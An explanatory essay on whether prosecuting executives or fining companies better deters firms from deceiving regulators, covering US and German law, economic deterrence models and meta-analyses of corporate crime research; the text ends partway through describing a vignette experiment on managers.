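# Prosecuting executives or fining the company: what deters firms from deceiving regulators

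## Who can be punished when a company misleads its regulator

Regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them. A drug maker runs its own trials and sends in the results, a carmaker supplies much of its own test data, and no agency has the staff to repeat all of that work. When a company submits false information, the state can punish the company, usually with a fine or a settlement (entity liability). It can also punish the people responsible, with prison, a personal fine or a ban from office (individual liability). Officials, judges and scholars have argued since at least the 1890s over how well each keeps companies honest.

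The argument has lasted because a company acts only through people, and the person who signs a false statement is often not the one who decided on it or gained from it. Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, gives the example of JP Morgan, whose London traders hid the falling value of a large derivatives book in 2012. The bank then gave investors figures that were wrong by nearly $1 billion. Senior managers had approved those figures and the bonuses that rewarded the traders for looking profitable, but on the public evidence the top managers did not know the numbers were false. Prosecuting the traders would leave the bonus scheme in place, and prosecuting the managers would target people who apparently did not knowingly lie. A fine on the bank would fall on its shareholders, who neither lied nor set the bonuses.

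### What prosecutors have to prove

American prosecutors have three main offences to choose from when someone deceives a federal agency, and each depends on what that person knew or intended.

The plainest offence is making a false statement. Under section 1001 of the criminal title of the U.S. Code, a person who knowingly and willfully lies to a federal agency about something material, or hides a material fact by a trick or scheme, faces up to five years in prison. The Ninth Circuit's *24.10 False Statement to Government Agency (18 U.S.C. § 1001)*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, requires proof that the defendant made a false statement, or used a document containing one, in a matter within the agency's jurisdiction. The statement must be material, meaning that it could have influenced the agency's decisions, whether or not the agency relied on it. The defendant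 must also have known that the statement was untrue and that the conduct was unlawful. Prosecutors need not show that the defendant knew a federal agency was involved, according to both this instruction and the Sixth Circuit's *Chapter 13.00*. Prosecutors use the section regularly. TRAC's *18 USC Sec. 1001*, a tally of federal cases, counts 218 prosecutions in fiscal 2026 up to March, though that figure covers lies of every kind, not only those by company staff.

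Conspiracy to defraud the United States can mean agreeing to obstruct a lawful government function by deceit, even if the government loses no money. The Department of Justice's *923. 18 U.S.C. § 371*, part of an archived manual for prosecutors, takes this definition from the 1924 Supreme Court case *Hammerschmidt v. United States*. The department's *925. Obstructing or Impairing Legitimate Government Activity* lists submitting false documents as one way to obstruct a government function. According to the Ninth Circuit's *11.2 Conspiracy to Defraud the United States*, prosecutors must prove that two or more people agreed to obstruct an agency by dishonest means, that the defendant joined them knowing at least one of their aims and intending to help, and that one of them took some step to carry out the plan. Someone who unknowingly helps the scheme is not a conspirator. The U.S. Code's *18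 USC § 371* again sets the maximum prison sentence at five years.

Wire fraud, a scheme to defraud that uses phone or electronic communications, carries up to 20 years in prison, but it is hard to apply to lies told to a regulator. The commentary on the Ninth Circuit's conspiracy instruction cites *United States v. Miller* (2020), which requires that the defendant intend to take money or property from the victim by deception. An agency that grants an approval has usually lost neither. The Supreme Court held in *Cleveland v. United States* (2000) that a state licence is not the property of the regulator that issues it. Prosecutors who want the longer sentence therefore generally need a victim who paid, such as a customer who bought the product.

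These requirements protect senior people more than junior ones. Buell observes that the employees who work closely enough with a product to have *mens rea*, the guilty state of mind that a crime requires, tend to be junior. At General Motors, an engineer corrected a faulty ignition switch without documenting the change. This misled the company's own lawyers and investigators while people kept dying in cars with the old part, and nobody told the general counsel about the problem.

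Officer certification, in which a named executive signs that a submission is accurate, only partly solves this problem. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on company accounts, an executive who certifies false financial statements commits a crime only if he or she knew they were false, and reliance on accountants or lawyers is a defence. Courts accept "willful blindness" in place of knowledge only where the defendant knew of a substantial risk and took active steps to avoid learning more, so a manager who merely overlooks warning signs does not meet the test. Buell concludes that the law gives managers a reason to stay uninformed.

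### How an employee's knowledge becomes the company's

A company has no mind of its own, so courts treat an employee's state of mind as the company's. This rule is called attribution, and in federal criminal law it goes back to *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). As *The Development and Evolution of the U.S. Law of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Beale, 2016) recounts, two of the railroad's managers had contracted to carry sugar from New York to Detroit at an illegal rebate of five cents on the published rate of 23 cents per hundred pounds. They acted for the railroad's benefit rather than their own. A manager was fined $1,000 per violation. The railroad was fined $18,000 per violation, or $108,000 in all, which is about $2.7 million in 2016 money. The railroad argued that its punishment was unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it.

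The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, had been pressing for company liability since 1891, and its reasons are still persuasive. Jurors were reluctant to convict an employee of a crime that benefited only his employer. Sometimes nobody could work out which employee was responsible. And the public lost respect for a law that let the real beneficiary go free.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability*, the modern rule is that a company is guilty when an employee or agent commits the crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This applies even if the employee is quite junior or the company expressly forbade the act. Many states and the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law, are less strict, and the company's guilt may depend on misconduct by senior management.

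The law is less settled when no single employee knew enough to be guilty. If one engineer knows a test result and a colleague who never saw it writes the report to the regulator, it is unclear whether prosecutors can combine the knowledge and the report to show that the company knowingly lied. *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It's Too Narrow* (2021) treats this kind of gap as a more serious fault in American rules for attributing guilt to companies than the opposite problem, in which a rogue employee makes a decent company guilty. Prosecutors can mostly manage that problem by choosing which cases to bring, but they have no such remedy for harms that many people cause together or for wrongs committed by algorithms. If software misleads a regulator and no employee knows of it, there is no guilty knowledge to attribute.

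German criminal law applies only to human beings, so a company cannot commit a crime in Germany. The authorities can instead impose an administrative fine on a company when one of its leading people commits an offence in that role, and failing to supervise staff properly counts as such an offence. They need to show only that the manager deliberately or carelessly omitted supervision that would have prevented the deception or made it much harder, even if the manager did not know about it. The punitive part of the fine is capped at €10 million, but the authorities can add the company's entire economic gain, which made up nearly all of Volkswagen's fine. Individual employees can still be prosecuted for fraud.

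### How a case against a company ends

Few company cases reach a jury. Companies more often plead guilty or settle, partly because a convicted company can lose licences and government contracts, which matter more to some firms than the fine. Beale counts fewer than 200 companies convicted in federal court in each year from 2007 to 2015. Judges can also put a convicted company on probation, a period of court supervision, and did so in 76.8% of convictions in fiscal 2015.

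A company can avoid conviction by settling with prosecutors. In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the company keeps to the terms. In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), they agree not to pursue a charge on the same condition. The terms often include internal reforms as well as a payment, and sometimes an outside monitor to check whether the company is carrying out the reforms. Prosecutors signed 404 publicly known DPAs and NPAs from 2000 through 2015. Beale writes that a DPA needs a court's approval, but federal appeals courts in 2016 and 2017 left judges very little room to refuse one.

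Prosecutors can also decline to charge at all, which lawyers call a declination. In March 2026 the Department of Justice issued its first corporate enforcement policy for all criminal cases, which relies more on declinations. According to Davis Polk's *DOJ Announces Self-Disclosure Policy All Criminal Cases* (2026), a law firm's summary, a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and puts things right receives a declination with no penalty and no monitor, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as pervasive wrongdoing. Under an earlier policy of the Department's Criminal Division, a company had to pay back its gains from the misconduct to qualify. A company that reports in good faith but misses the conditions can still expect an NPA, which according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* lasts under three years, requires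 no monitor and takes 50% to 75% off the low end of the recommended fine.

Cooperation credit, the lighter treatment a firm receives for helping prosecutors, links the firm's liability to that of its employees. Prosecutors struggle to find out who did what inside a large firm. The firm can tell them, and it has a reason to do so when providing evidence against its employees reduces its penalty.

### Punishing a person

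Only individuals can be sent to prison. A convicted person can also be fined, and in securities cases a court can bar them from serving as a director or officer of a listed company. Financial penalties may not fall fully on the individual, because indemnification and directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance let the company or its insurer pay costs that its directors and officers would otherwise bear. Buell notes that the law limits this for criminal or bad-faith conduct, and nobody else can serve a manager's prison sentence. But companies routinely advance the cost of a criminal defence and seldom recover it.

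Individuals are also harder to convict than companies. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, BP pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4 billion. Prosecutors charged a BP employee, David Rainey, with obstruction, alleging that he had concealed how much oil was flowing from the well, but a jury acquitted him.

Under the American responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors can convict a manager who had the power to prevent certain violations and failed to use it, without proving that the manager knew about them. The doctrine began with the prosecution of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a Buffalo company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label, including some that were adulterated or misbranded. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree about the company, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). In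 a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the Court accepted that the law could put the risk on someone "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the doctrine to the president of a much larger business, John Park of Acme Markets, a grocery chain based in Philadelphia. Food and Drug Administration inspectors had found rat droppings in the company's Baltimore warehouse, and Park had seen the agency's warning letter. He was fined $250. The Court held that prosecutors can convict an executive by showing that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he did not. A defendant can argue in response that he was powerless to do so.

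Buell knows of the doctrine only in the food and drug statute and the clean water and clean air laws, and he describes the offences as misdemeanours. They can still lead to prison. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for managers of an egg business whose products carried salmonella, although one judge agreed only because there was also evidence of negligence. The doctrine depends on a statute that does not mention knowledge, so it does not cover the false statement offence, which mentions it explicitly. Congress could write a new offence for executives who fail to prevent deception, but Buell's main objection is that a manager who knew nothing of a fraud does not deserve prison for it. Britain has tried a middle course for banks, where a senior manager who knowingly risks a bank's failure, and whose conduct falls far below what is reasonable, faces up to seven years in prison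 if the bank collapses.

### What the punishment is for

People want tougher penalties for different reasons. General deterrence aims to discourage others from committing the same offence. Retribution gives wrongdoers what they deserve, regardless of how it affects anyone else's behaviour. Incapacitation takes away the means to offend again, for instance through prison or a ban from office. Reform aims to change the offender, as monitors and compliance programmes are meant to do. Evidence that a penalty achieves one of these aims does not show that it achieves another. For example, if a company behaves well for five years under a monitor, that is some evidence of reform, but its competitors may not have changed their behaviour.

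Officials give more than one reason for prosecuting individuals. In a 2015 memo, Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates told prosecutors to pursue them. According to Beale, Yates defended the memo as a way to deter wrongdoing, hold the proper parties responsible and keep the public's confidence.

Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York whom Beale quotes, argued in 2014 that successful prosecutions of individuals deter far more than compliance programmes, which he thought were often "little more than window-dressing". He also noted that prosecutors can convict a company only by proving that one of its agents committed the crime, and asked why, if they can prove that, they don't indict the manager. Buell answers that the people prosecutors can convict are often not the ones whose decisions produced the crime. He thinks a criminal case against the company can put pressure on senior managers whom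 the law cannot otherwise reach. He offers this as a second-best measure and concedes that the claim is "riddled with empirical uncertainties".

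## What economic theory says about fining the company or punishing the person

In the basic economic model, a penalty deters deception when the chance of detection (p) multiplied by the penalty (F) exceeds the deceiver's gain (G), or p × F > G. The product p × F is the expected penalty, which is the average penalty per attempt if the deceiver took the same gamble many times.

Suppose a company saves the $500 million cost of a recall by hiding a safety defect from its regulator, which has a 10% chance of finding out. The fine would have to be $5 billion to match the saving on average, since 10% of $5 billion is $500 million. If the company can pay no more than $3 billion, the expected fine is at most $300 million, and lying leaves the company at least $200 million better off on average.

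The size of the fine needed depends on that 10%. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, cite an estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed companies come to light. At that rate, a fine of $1.5 billion would match the saving, and this company could pay it. But Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, gave reasons to expect that lies about safety or pollution are less likely to be detected than price-fixing. Price-fixing involves rival firms, so many people know about it and any of them can talk. A single firm can hide a bad test result, and the people it harms may never learn why they fell ill.

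### When a fine on the company is enough

A fine on the company changes an employee's behaviour only if the company passes the incentive on, through pay, promotion and dismissal. Economists of the Chicago School thought companies would do this well. Coffee reports their argument that a firm already monitors its staff and can dismiss someone on suspicion, without proving anything in court. On this view, if the fine is large enough, the firm will discipline its own people and the state doesn't need to punish them.

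Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, show when this fails. Their model concerns careless accidents, but the same limit applies to lies. In their example, an accident does $500,000 of harm. Its probability is 4% if the employee is careless and 1% if he is careful, and being careful costs him $2,000 in effort. Care is worthwhile because it prevents $15,000 of expected harm. But the most the company can do after an accident is withhold his pay of about $32,000. Cutting the risk of that loss by three percentage points is worth only about $970 to him, so the company can't get him to be careful, even though it pays for all the harm.

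If the state can take another $100,000 from the employee that the company could not, he stands to lose about $133,000. Taking care is then worth about $4,000 to him, so he takes care. In another of Polinsky and Shavell's calculations, where an accident would do $1 million of harm, the company can give its employee the right incentive only if it can seize at least $939,000 of his assets, and few employees have that much. Polinsky and Shavell add that dismissal hurts less when other jobs are available, and that someone who can hide his part in a decision, or who worked on it in a team, may expect no punishment.

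The manager who approved the concealment in the first example earned a $1 million bonus for it. His employer can dismiss him and perhaps recover the bonus, but he can't reimburse it for a $3 billion fine. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) points out that a manager may also have retired or changed employers before anyone discovers the wrong. The threat of dismissal also does little to deter a manager who expects to lose his job unless he cheats.

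The state has stronger tools. It can threaten to jail people who don't pay their fines, which gives them a reason to borrow from friends and relatives to pay. When they have no more money to pay, it can use prison as a penalty in its own right. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) describe prison as a second-best sanction because it costs public money and wastes the prisoner's time, but say it may be worth using when a person's limited assets or a legal cap make fines too weak.

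Honest companies may even welcome penalties on their staff. In the accident example, fining employees lowers the company's cost per unit of output from $50,000 to $37,000 because they cause fewer accidents. That figure assumes the state reduces the company's liability by whatever the employee pays. Polinsky and Shavell recommend this reduction because employees demand higher wages for the risk of a fine, so the company would otherwise pay twice. Arlen and Kraakman reject it for deliberate wrongdoing and would leave the company's liability at the full social cost. They argue that a company that doesn't want a crime has no reason to compensate staff for the risk of being punished for committing it. Their view fits lies to a regulator better, at least when the company really doesn't want the lie.

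### Where fines run out

Suppose deterring a company would take a $5 billion fine, but it can pay only $3 billion. Coffee called this gap the "deterrence trap". Raising the fine beyond what the company can pay adds no deterrence. He thought this would be common, because many corporate crimes are easy to hide and involve large sums. Suppressing evidence of a drug's side effects, for example, can let its maker keep an entire market.

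Large fines also hurt people who had no part in the lie. Shareholders lose first, then bondholders and other lenders, whose loans become riskier. The company may lay off workers if the fine threatens its solvency. Where competition is weak, it may raise prices to recover some of the fine, and the customers who pay them may be the people the law was supposed to protect. In the worked example, a $3 billion fine could cause all these harms and still be too small to deter the company.

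Judges and officials limit penalties because they foresee the damage. After the electrical equipment price-fixing conspiracy of the 1950s, General Electric paid the largest fine, $437,500, which was less than 0.3% of its net profit for the year. A safety agency could have sought $1 million from a manufacturer whose cribs had strangled several infants. The agency accepted $175,000, apparently because a fight over the full amount would have delayed warnings and free repair kits for parents. Severe penalties can also frighten innocent companies into settling. A company with a 10% chance of losing a $30 million lawsuit does better, on average, to settle for $2.5 million.

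Coffee's remedy was to have a convicted company pay its fine in new shares, issued to a public fund for crime victims. This could raise the $3 billion ceiling if the company is short of cash but its shares are worth far more. The cost would fall on shareholders rather than workers. Managers would also be hurt, since the new shares would reduce the value of their stock options and make a hostile takeover easier.

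Forty years later, Coffee (2022) was still unimpressed by cash fines. *Crime and the Corporation* finds that even record fines seldom move a company's share price. Coffee also has less sympathy for shareholders than he once did, because institutions now hold over 70% of the stock in large American companies on average, and under Delaware law a majority can usually replace the board. But he concedes that these investors spread their money so widely that they gain little from watching any one company. If so, making them bear the fine may be fair, but it is unlikely to make them watch more closely.

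### Punishing the manager

The manager gains far less than the company does, which should make him easier to deter if prosecutors are likely enough to convict him. Suppose he would regard a prison sentence as equivalent to losing $20 million, and the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering the concealment. If discovery always led to conviction, his expected loss would be $2 million. To make that loss exceed his $1 million bonus, prosecutors must convict him in more than half of discovered cases. If they convict in only a quarter, his expected loss is $500,000, which is less than the bonus.

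So the manager can be deterred in a case where the company can't, if prosecutors convict managers in at least half of the cases that are discovered. That rate would be hard to reach, since American prosecutors charge individuals in only a minority of the cases they settle with companies.

The calculation also leaves out what happens to a manager who refuses to lie, which Coffee thought was often decisive. Head office sets a profit target and leaves the methods to a middle manager, who knows that others are waiting to take his job. If he dreads conviction three times as much as dismissal, a 25% chance of conviction for cheating balances a 75% chance of dismissal for missing the target. In the worked example, suppose that reporting the defect gives the manager a 50% chance of losing a job worth $2 million to him. Concealment is then worth $2 million to him, including the bonus, and even certain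 conviction after discovery would only offset that gain. At that point the pressure to lie has to be reduced, and only the company can do that.

Ford engineers once tampered with cars during federal certification tests, falsifying the emissions data the company gave to the Environmental Protection Agency. Ford paid $7 million in civil and criminal penalties. Coffee doubted that senior managers had even tacitly approved, because nobody could have rigged the tests for long without being caught. On his reading, the fraud was bad for the company, and the risk of corporate fines hadn't prevented it.

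A company that profits from the lie can cancel the threat against its managers by paying them enough. If prosecutors convict in 60% of discovered cases, the manager's expected loss is $1.2 million, so he turns down the $1 million bonus. But the company can offer $1.5 million. Even if every discovered case ended in conviction, his expected loss would be $2 million, which the company could easily cover from the $200 million it expects to clear from the concealment.

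A company can weaken fines on its managers without offering them an explicit bribe. In a model by Admati and colleagues, shareholders choose a stock-based pay contract that maximises profit after fines. When the government fines managers, the company can give them a larger equity stake, which raises their share of the profits from misconduct and offsets some or all of the fine. It can also promise to cover their costs or buy insurance for them, as happened when insurers paid most of Volkswagen's settlement with former executives. But the model covers fines, not prison, and some managers won't risk prison for any amount a company would pay. Admati and colleagues also cite a 2005 model of tax evasion by Crocker and Slemrod, in which changes in pay weaken the penalties but fines on the manager generally still deter better than fines on the company.

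Splitting a fine between two people can also backfire. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) models contestants who compete on behalf of managers. When the expected fine is low, moving part of it from the contestant to the manager never reduces cheating and can increase it. When the expected fine is high, sharing it never increases cheating and can reduce it if the split is right. A small fine, once divided, may be too light to deter either person. Prison avoids this problem because jailing a manager doesn't shorten the engineer's sentence.

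### Objections to relying on individuals

These calculations all assume that someone can be convicted. When no single employee knew enough to be guilty, the chance of a conviction may be zero, in which case a longer sentence does not increase the expected punishment. Buell says General Motors staff joked about the "GM salute", in which an employee crossed his arms and pointed to the people on either side as the ones to blame.

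A fine on the company works even when responsibility is this diffuse, and it gives the company a reason to make responsibility clearer. Arlen and Kraakman suggest internal checks that make misconduct harder, such as having outside lawyers review disclosures. They think the company can choose among such measures better than a court can, because it knows how its own business runs.

Scapegoating is a danger even when prosecutors can convict someone. Coffee warned that large firms see middle managers as replaceable. If the state punished only individuals, senior executives could express shock at a subordinate's crime, hire a replacement and demand the same results. Coffee therefore wanted prosecutors to pursue the company and the individual together, which is also cheaper because the same evidence can be used against both. By 2022 he put more weight on making the company hand over the people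 responsible, since senior executives can be deterred but are hard for outsiders to identify. But senior executives usually have a large say in what the company hands over, which weakens this approach.

Punishing individuals can also make employees too cautious. Polinsky and Shavell would punish employees only when they fall below a set standard of care, while holding the company liable regardless of fault. Employees then have a strong reason to meet the standard, and the state seldom has to imprison anyone. But they note that if courts sometimes punish careful employees by mistake, staff may take excessive precautions or avoid useful work. Severe penalties may also lead innocent people to plead guilty rather than risk a trial. The worry seems smaller for deliberate lies, because prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false. It is greater for proposals to punish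 managers who didn't know.

Arlen and Kornhauser, summarising their recent research on the website ProMarket, argue that all these calculations rest on a mistaken picture of human behaviour, because people seldom weigh costs and benefits in full. Most ethical decisions are fast and intuitive, and people tend to act in their own interest unless the situation makes the wrong obvious. Shame and guilt can restrain them, but a company can weaken both by encouraging loyalty to the team, leaving people no time to think, or dividing a decision among so many of them that nobody feels guilty.

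Some legal scholars have concluded from research on social norms that the law should rely mainly on condemning wrongdoing. Arlen and Kornhauser think this would fail without penalties on the company, because employees learn from the people around them whether a law matters. When a company keeps promoting a high earner who breaks the rules, its staff learn that the rules are optional. If Arlen and Kornhauser are right, a fine on the company affects more than the manager's bonus, because it also gives the company a reason to stop giving employees excuses for breaking the rules.

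### Getting the company to police itself

Arlen and Kraakman write that if everyone were rational and could pay for the harm they caused, punishing individuals would be enough in most cases. In practice, employees can't pay, and the state struggles to catch them. The company can often find out who did what more cheaply than the state can. But strict liability can discourage the company from investigating, because it makes the company pay for any employee's crime, however hard it tried to prevent it.

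Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone at the company hides a defect and, if they do, a 10% chance that the regulator finds out. A $3 billion fine would therefore cost the company $60 million on average. An audit team would halve the chance of concealment to 10%, but its reports would raise the chance of detection to 30%, so the expected cost would rise to $90 million. The company would be worse off for reducing deception, even before paying the auditors' salaries.

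The problem is worse after the lie has been told, because an investigation can no longer prevent it but may produce the evidence that convicts the company. Employees can work this out, so they may not believe a company's promise to investigate and report them. Hamdani and Klement find a related effect in professional firms, such as accounting partnerships. The threat of a penalty that destroys the whole firm, as happened to Arthur Andersen, might discourage monitoring.

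Arlen and Kraakman propose a high penalty, reduced for companies that monitor their staff, investigate suspicions and report what they find. In the example, the audit team would lower the company's expected bill if having one cut the fine to below $2 billion. They would still charge a company that did all three the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that it bears the full cost of its employees' wrongdoing.

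A company that polices itself also makes its managers easier to deter. If the chance of detection rises from 10% to 30%, the manager with the $1 million bonus faces an expected loss of $6 million × c. To deter him, prosecutors then need to convict in only about one discovered case in six, rather than one in two. That rate is easier to reach if the company also hands over evidence against him. The best theoretical argument for using both kinds of liability is that pressure on the company makes the threat to the manager credible.

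Cutting the fine to encourage audits works only if the company doesn't want the lie. The audit calculations above left out the $500 million that each concealment saves. With that included, a company without an audit team expects to make $40 million (a 20% chance of a $200 million net gain). To make having an audit team equally attractive, the government would have to cut the fine to about $333 million. At a 30% chance of detection, the expected fine would then be $100 million for a lie that saves $500 million, and the company would have good reason to reward more lying.

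Admati and colleagues regard the case for generous penalty discounts as highly questionable. In their model, large discounts for compliance programmes or self-reporting can make already profitable misconduct more profitable, and total harm can rise even if the authorities discover each scheme sooner.

Arlen and Kornhauser, by contrast, want substantial rewards for companies that report themselves and identify the individuals responsible, because officials rarely detect misconduct without help. They would not exempt a company merely for having a compliance programme, however effective it looks, because too much of what influences employees lies outside the programme.

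The two positions are closer than they appear, because Arlen and Kornhauser assume penalties high enough that companies don't profit from misconduct, while Admati and colleagues start from the case where companies do. The effect of a policy such as the Department of Justice's offer not to charge companies that report themselves therefore depends largely on whether the company has to give up what it gained. If it must return the $500 million, the lie earns it nothing, even if it reports the lie and pays no fine.

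## Experiments and pooled reviews of deterrence research

Economists can use theory to calculate how large a penalty would need to be, but not to establish how managers respond to one. Researchers have been trying to measure managers' responses since the 1970s, mostly with weak results. The Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of what works in education, criminal justice and social welfare, made the first systematic attempt to combine their findings.

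Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) searched 41 databases and other sources for their review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, using 69 search terms, such as "fine and corporate misconduct". They accepted almost any method, from laboratory experiments to statistical analysis of agency records, and included unpublished work. A study had to be in English, date from before 2012 and measure how a legal intervention affected corporate offending. They found 265 eligible studies, but many did not report enough data to calculate the size of an effect. According to the publisher's abstract, the review summarises 106 studies and the quality of the evidence is low.

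The review sorts interventions into six types:

- laws
- punitive sanctions, such as arrest, prosecution and fines
- regulatory policies, such as inspections and agency budgets
- non-punitive actions, such as warning letters
- other measures
- several measures at once

Simpson and colleagues calculated two kinds of average. A correlation measures how closely stricter enforcement goes with less offending, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A standardised difference is the gap in offending between two groups, such as companies that face a law and companies that don't, measured in standard deviations. In both cases a positive number means less offending. If the 95% interval includes zero, the results are consistent with the intervention having no effect.

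The main results, from studies that compared people or companies without following them over time, were as follows.

| Intervention | Whose offending | Type of average | Results pooled | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Companies | Difference | 5 | 0.021 | −0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | Individuals | Correlation | 11 | 0.029 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Punitive sanctions | Individuals | Difference | 6 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.15 |
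| Punitive sanctions | Companies | Correlation | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | Companies | Difference | 5 | 0.204 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policies | Individuals | Correlation | 2 | 0.095 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Regulatory policies | Companies | Correlation | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policies | Companies | Difference | 8 | 0.871 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Several at once | Individuals | Correlation | 5 | 0.096 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
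| Several at once | Companies | Correlation | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

None of the averages for punitive sanctions is clearly different from zero, but this doesn't prove that punishment fails. The last interval for companies is so wide that punishment could greatly reduce offending or greatly increase it. Hardly any studies followed offenders over time, which would have been more convincing. Two that did so for punished companies gave an average of −0.053 (−0.12 to 0.01), which points slightly towards more offending.

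The results for regulatory policies conflict. Eight comparisons between groups of companies show a large reduction in offending, while 18 correlations show none. Simpson and colleagues write in their summary that no company-level effect of regulation was significant, but their results include an effect of 0.871 that was clearly significant.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, uses the review to label legal strategies against corporate crime "Ineffective". That label is harsher than the evidence justifies. The rating covers individuals as well as companies, although it is based only on the company results. For regulatory policies, CrimeSolutions cites the 18 correlations but omits the eight group comparisons. It also omits the studies of several measures at once, which had the most consistent results.

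### Who offended and who was punished

The split between individuals and companies records only whose offending the researchers measured. A study of whether a fine on the company makes its managers less willing to break the law would count as a study of individuals. Simpson and colleagues also put punishments of companies and punishments of managers in the same category, so these averages can't show whether it is better to fine the company or prosecute the manager.

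When Simpson and colleagues separated the correlations by type of offence, punitive sanctions were associated with less financial offending by companies but, unexpectedly, more by individuals. They read this as a hint that punishing companies may deter financial crime better than punishing individuals. The evidence is weak, because the result for individuals did not appear in the group comparisons and each subgroup contained very few studies. The interpretation also depends on the assumption that the offender is always the one punished.

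The true effects may be smaller than the averages. Older studies and those without statistical controls tended to find more deterrence from punishment. In the two categories where Simpson and colleagues could compare designs, experiments found less deterrence than other studies. One explanation they offer is that prosecution also damages a company's reputation, and that damage may be what deters.

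### Combining measures

Only interventions that combined several measures showed a consistent deterrent effect on both individuals and companies. The effect is small, since a correlation of about 0.1 means that differences in enforcement account for roughly 1% of the variation in offending.

In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) pooled 80 effect sizes from 58 studies and reached a similar result. Combined measures consistently reduced offending by individuals and by companies. Of the measures tested alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and that result depended on the type of study. Punitive sanctions alone had no reliable effect. The agreement between the two reviews is weaker support than it may seem, because all four researchers behind *What Works?* had also worked on the earlier review and were pooling much the same kind of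 research.

Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend that agencies use a mixture of interventions, as police have done against gang violence with a strategy called "pulling levers". They argue that corporate offenders and offences vary so much that no single measure is likely to suit all of them.

This finding doesn't necessarily support fining the company and prosecuting its managers together, as Coffee recommended on theoretical grounds, because the studies often combined other measures. The 2014 review put a study in the combined category when it had merged several measures into one score that couldn't be separated afterwards. For example, a survey might add together how likely managers thought prosecution was and how likely they thought an inspection was. A link between a higher score and less offending doesn't show that prosecution adds anything to the effect of inspection.

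There are also signs that the effect is inflated. For combined measures, published studies found significantly more deterrence than unpublished ones, as would happen if researchers or journals left disappointing results unpublished. Among studies of individuals, experiments found less deterrence from combined measures than other studies did.

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), a handbook chapter that shares its title with the Campbell review, relies heavily on this pooled research but also covers other studies. It concludes that new laws alone are ineffective and that arrest and imprisonment work inconsistently. Some evidence supports fines, but they apparently work only when they are very high, and then only for a short time. If that is right, Coffee's deterrence trap is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one, because many companies may be unable to pay fines large enough to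 deter them.

### Inspections

*In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016), a commentary on the 2016 meta-analysis, singles out more frequent inspections as particularly important. They deter by raising the chance of detection, which increases the expected penalty without a larger fine. Schell-Busey and colleagues also favour consistent inspections, along with cooperation or education aimed at the whole industry. Braithwaite has a stake in this question because he helped develop the theory that regulators should combine persuasion with increasingly severe sanctions. He accepts that the research does not yet show which mixture of punishment and persuasion works best.

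The 18 company-level correlations are a problem for this view, because on average they show slightly more offending where regulation is stricter. Simpson and colleagues speculate that too much regulation may provoke companies into defiance. A simpler explanation is that agencies send more inspectors to companies they already distrust, and those inspectors find more violations. A study that looks at each company only once can't easily distinguish these explanations.

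Braithwaite would avoid part of this problem by measuring harm. Governments care about safety offences mainly because people are killed or injured at work, so he thinks researchers should ask whether inspections reduce deaths and injuries, even if nobody counts the offences. He notes that studies outside the meta-analysis have linked inspections to lower injury or accident rates.

His suggestion is especially useful for studying deception. A company that successfully lies to its regulator appears in official records as law-abiding, so a study based on those records would miss the deception. Someone who measures the pollution or injuries independently may notice that the records are wrong. Similarly, an inspector who takes an independent sample can expose a false test report, but one who only checks that the company has filed the report probably won't.

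### Experiments on managers' choices

Penalties on managers and penalties on companies are hard to compare using real cases, because prosecutors choose whom to charge and the cases differ in many other ways. Vignette experiments avoid this problem. Participants read a short story in which they are, for example, a manager who could profit by breaking a rule, and then say what they would do. Different participants read different versions, which vary the likely penalty or who would bear it. If the answers differ between versions, the changed detail is the likely cause.

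Sooy (2016), in *How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance*, compared penalties on the manager with penalties on the company. His main interest was settlements in which the accused neither admits nor denies fault. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, resolved about 90% of its enforcement actions this way from 2012 to 2014. Critics said this turned penalties into a business expense. The SEC replied that quick settlements let it pursue more offenders.

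Sooy recruited 480 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had worked for 14 years on average, and about two-thirds had supervised other people. Some played a plant manager whose factory gave off a toxic gas. The law required the manager to run expensive pollution controls at least 80% of the time. Others played an underwriter who was taking a company public and had received bad news about it. The law required the underwriter to share the news with investors, but doing so would mean a smaller bonus.

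Sooy varied three features of the penalty:

- whether it fell on the manager or on the company
- whether a settlement required a public admission of fault
- whether the expected fine was larger or smaller than the gain from breaking the rule

In the underwriter's story, participants could break the rule, do the legal minimum or comply fully. Even minimal disclosure would cost $25,000 in pay. The small penalty was a 5% chance of a $25,000 fine, and the large penalty was a more than 50% chance of a $2 million fine.

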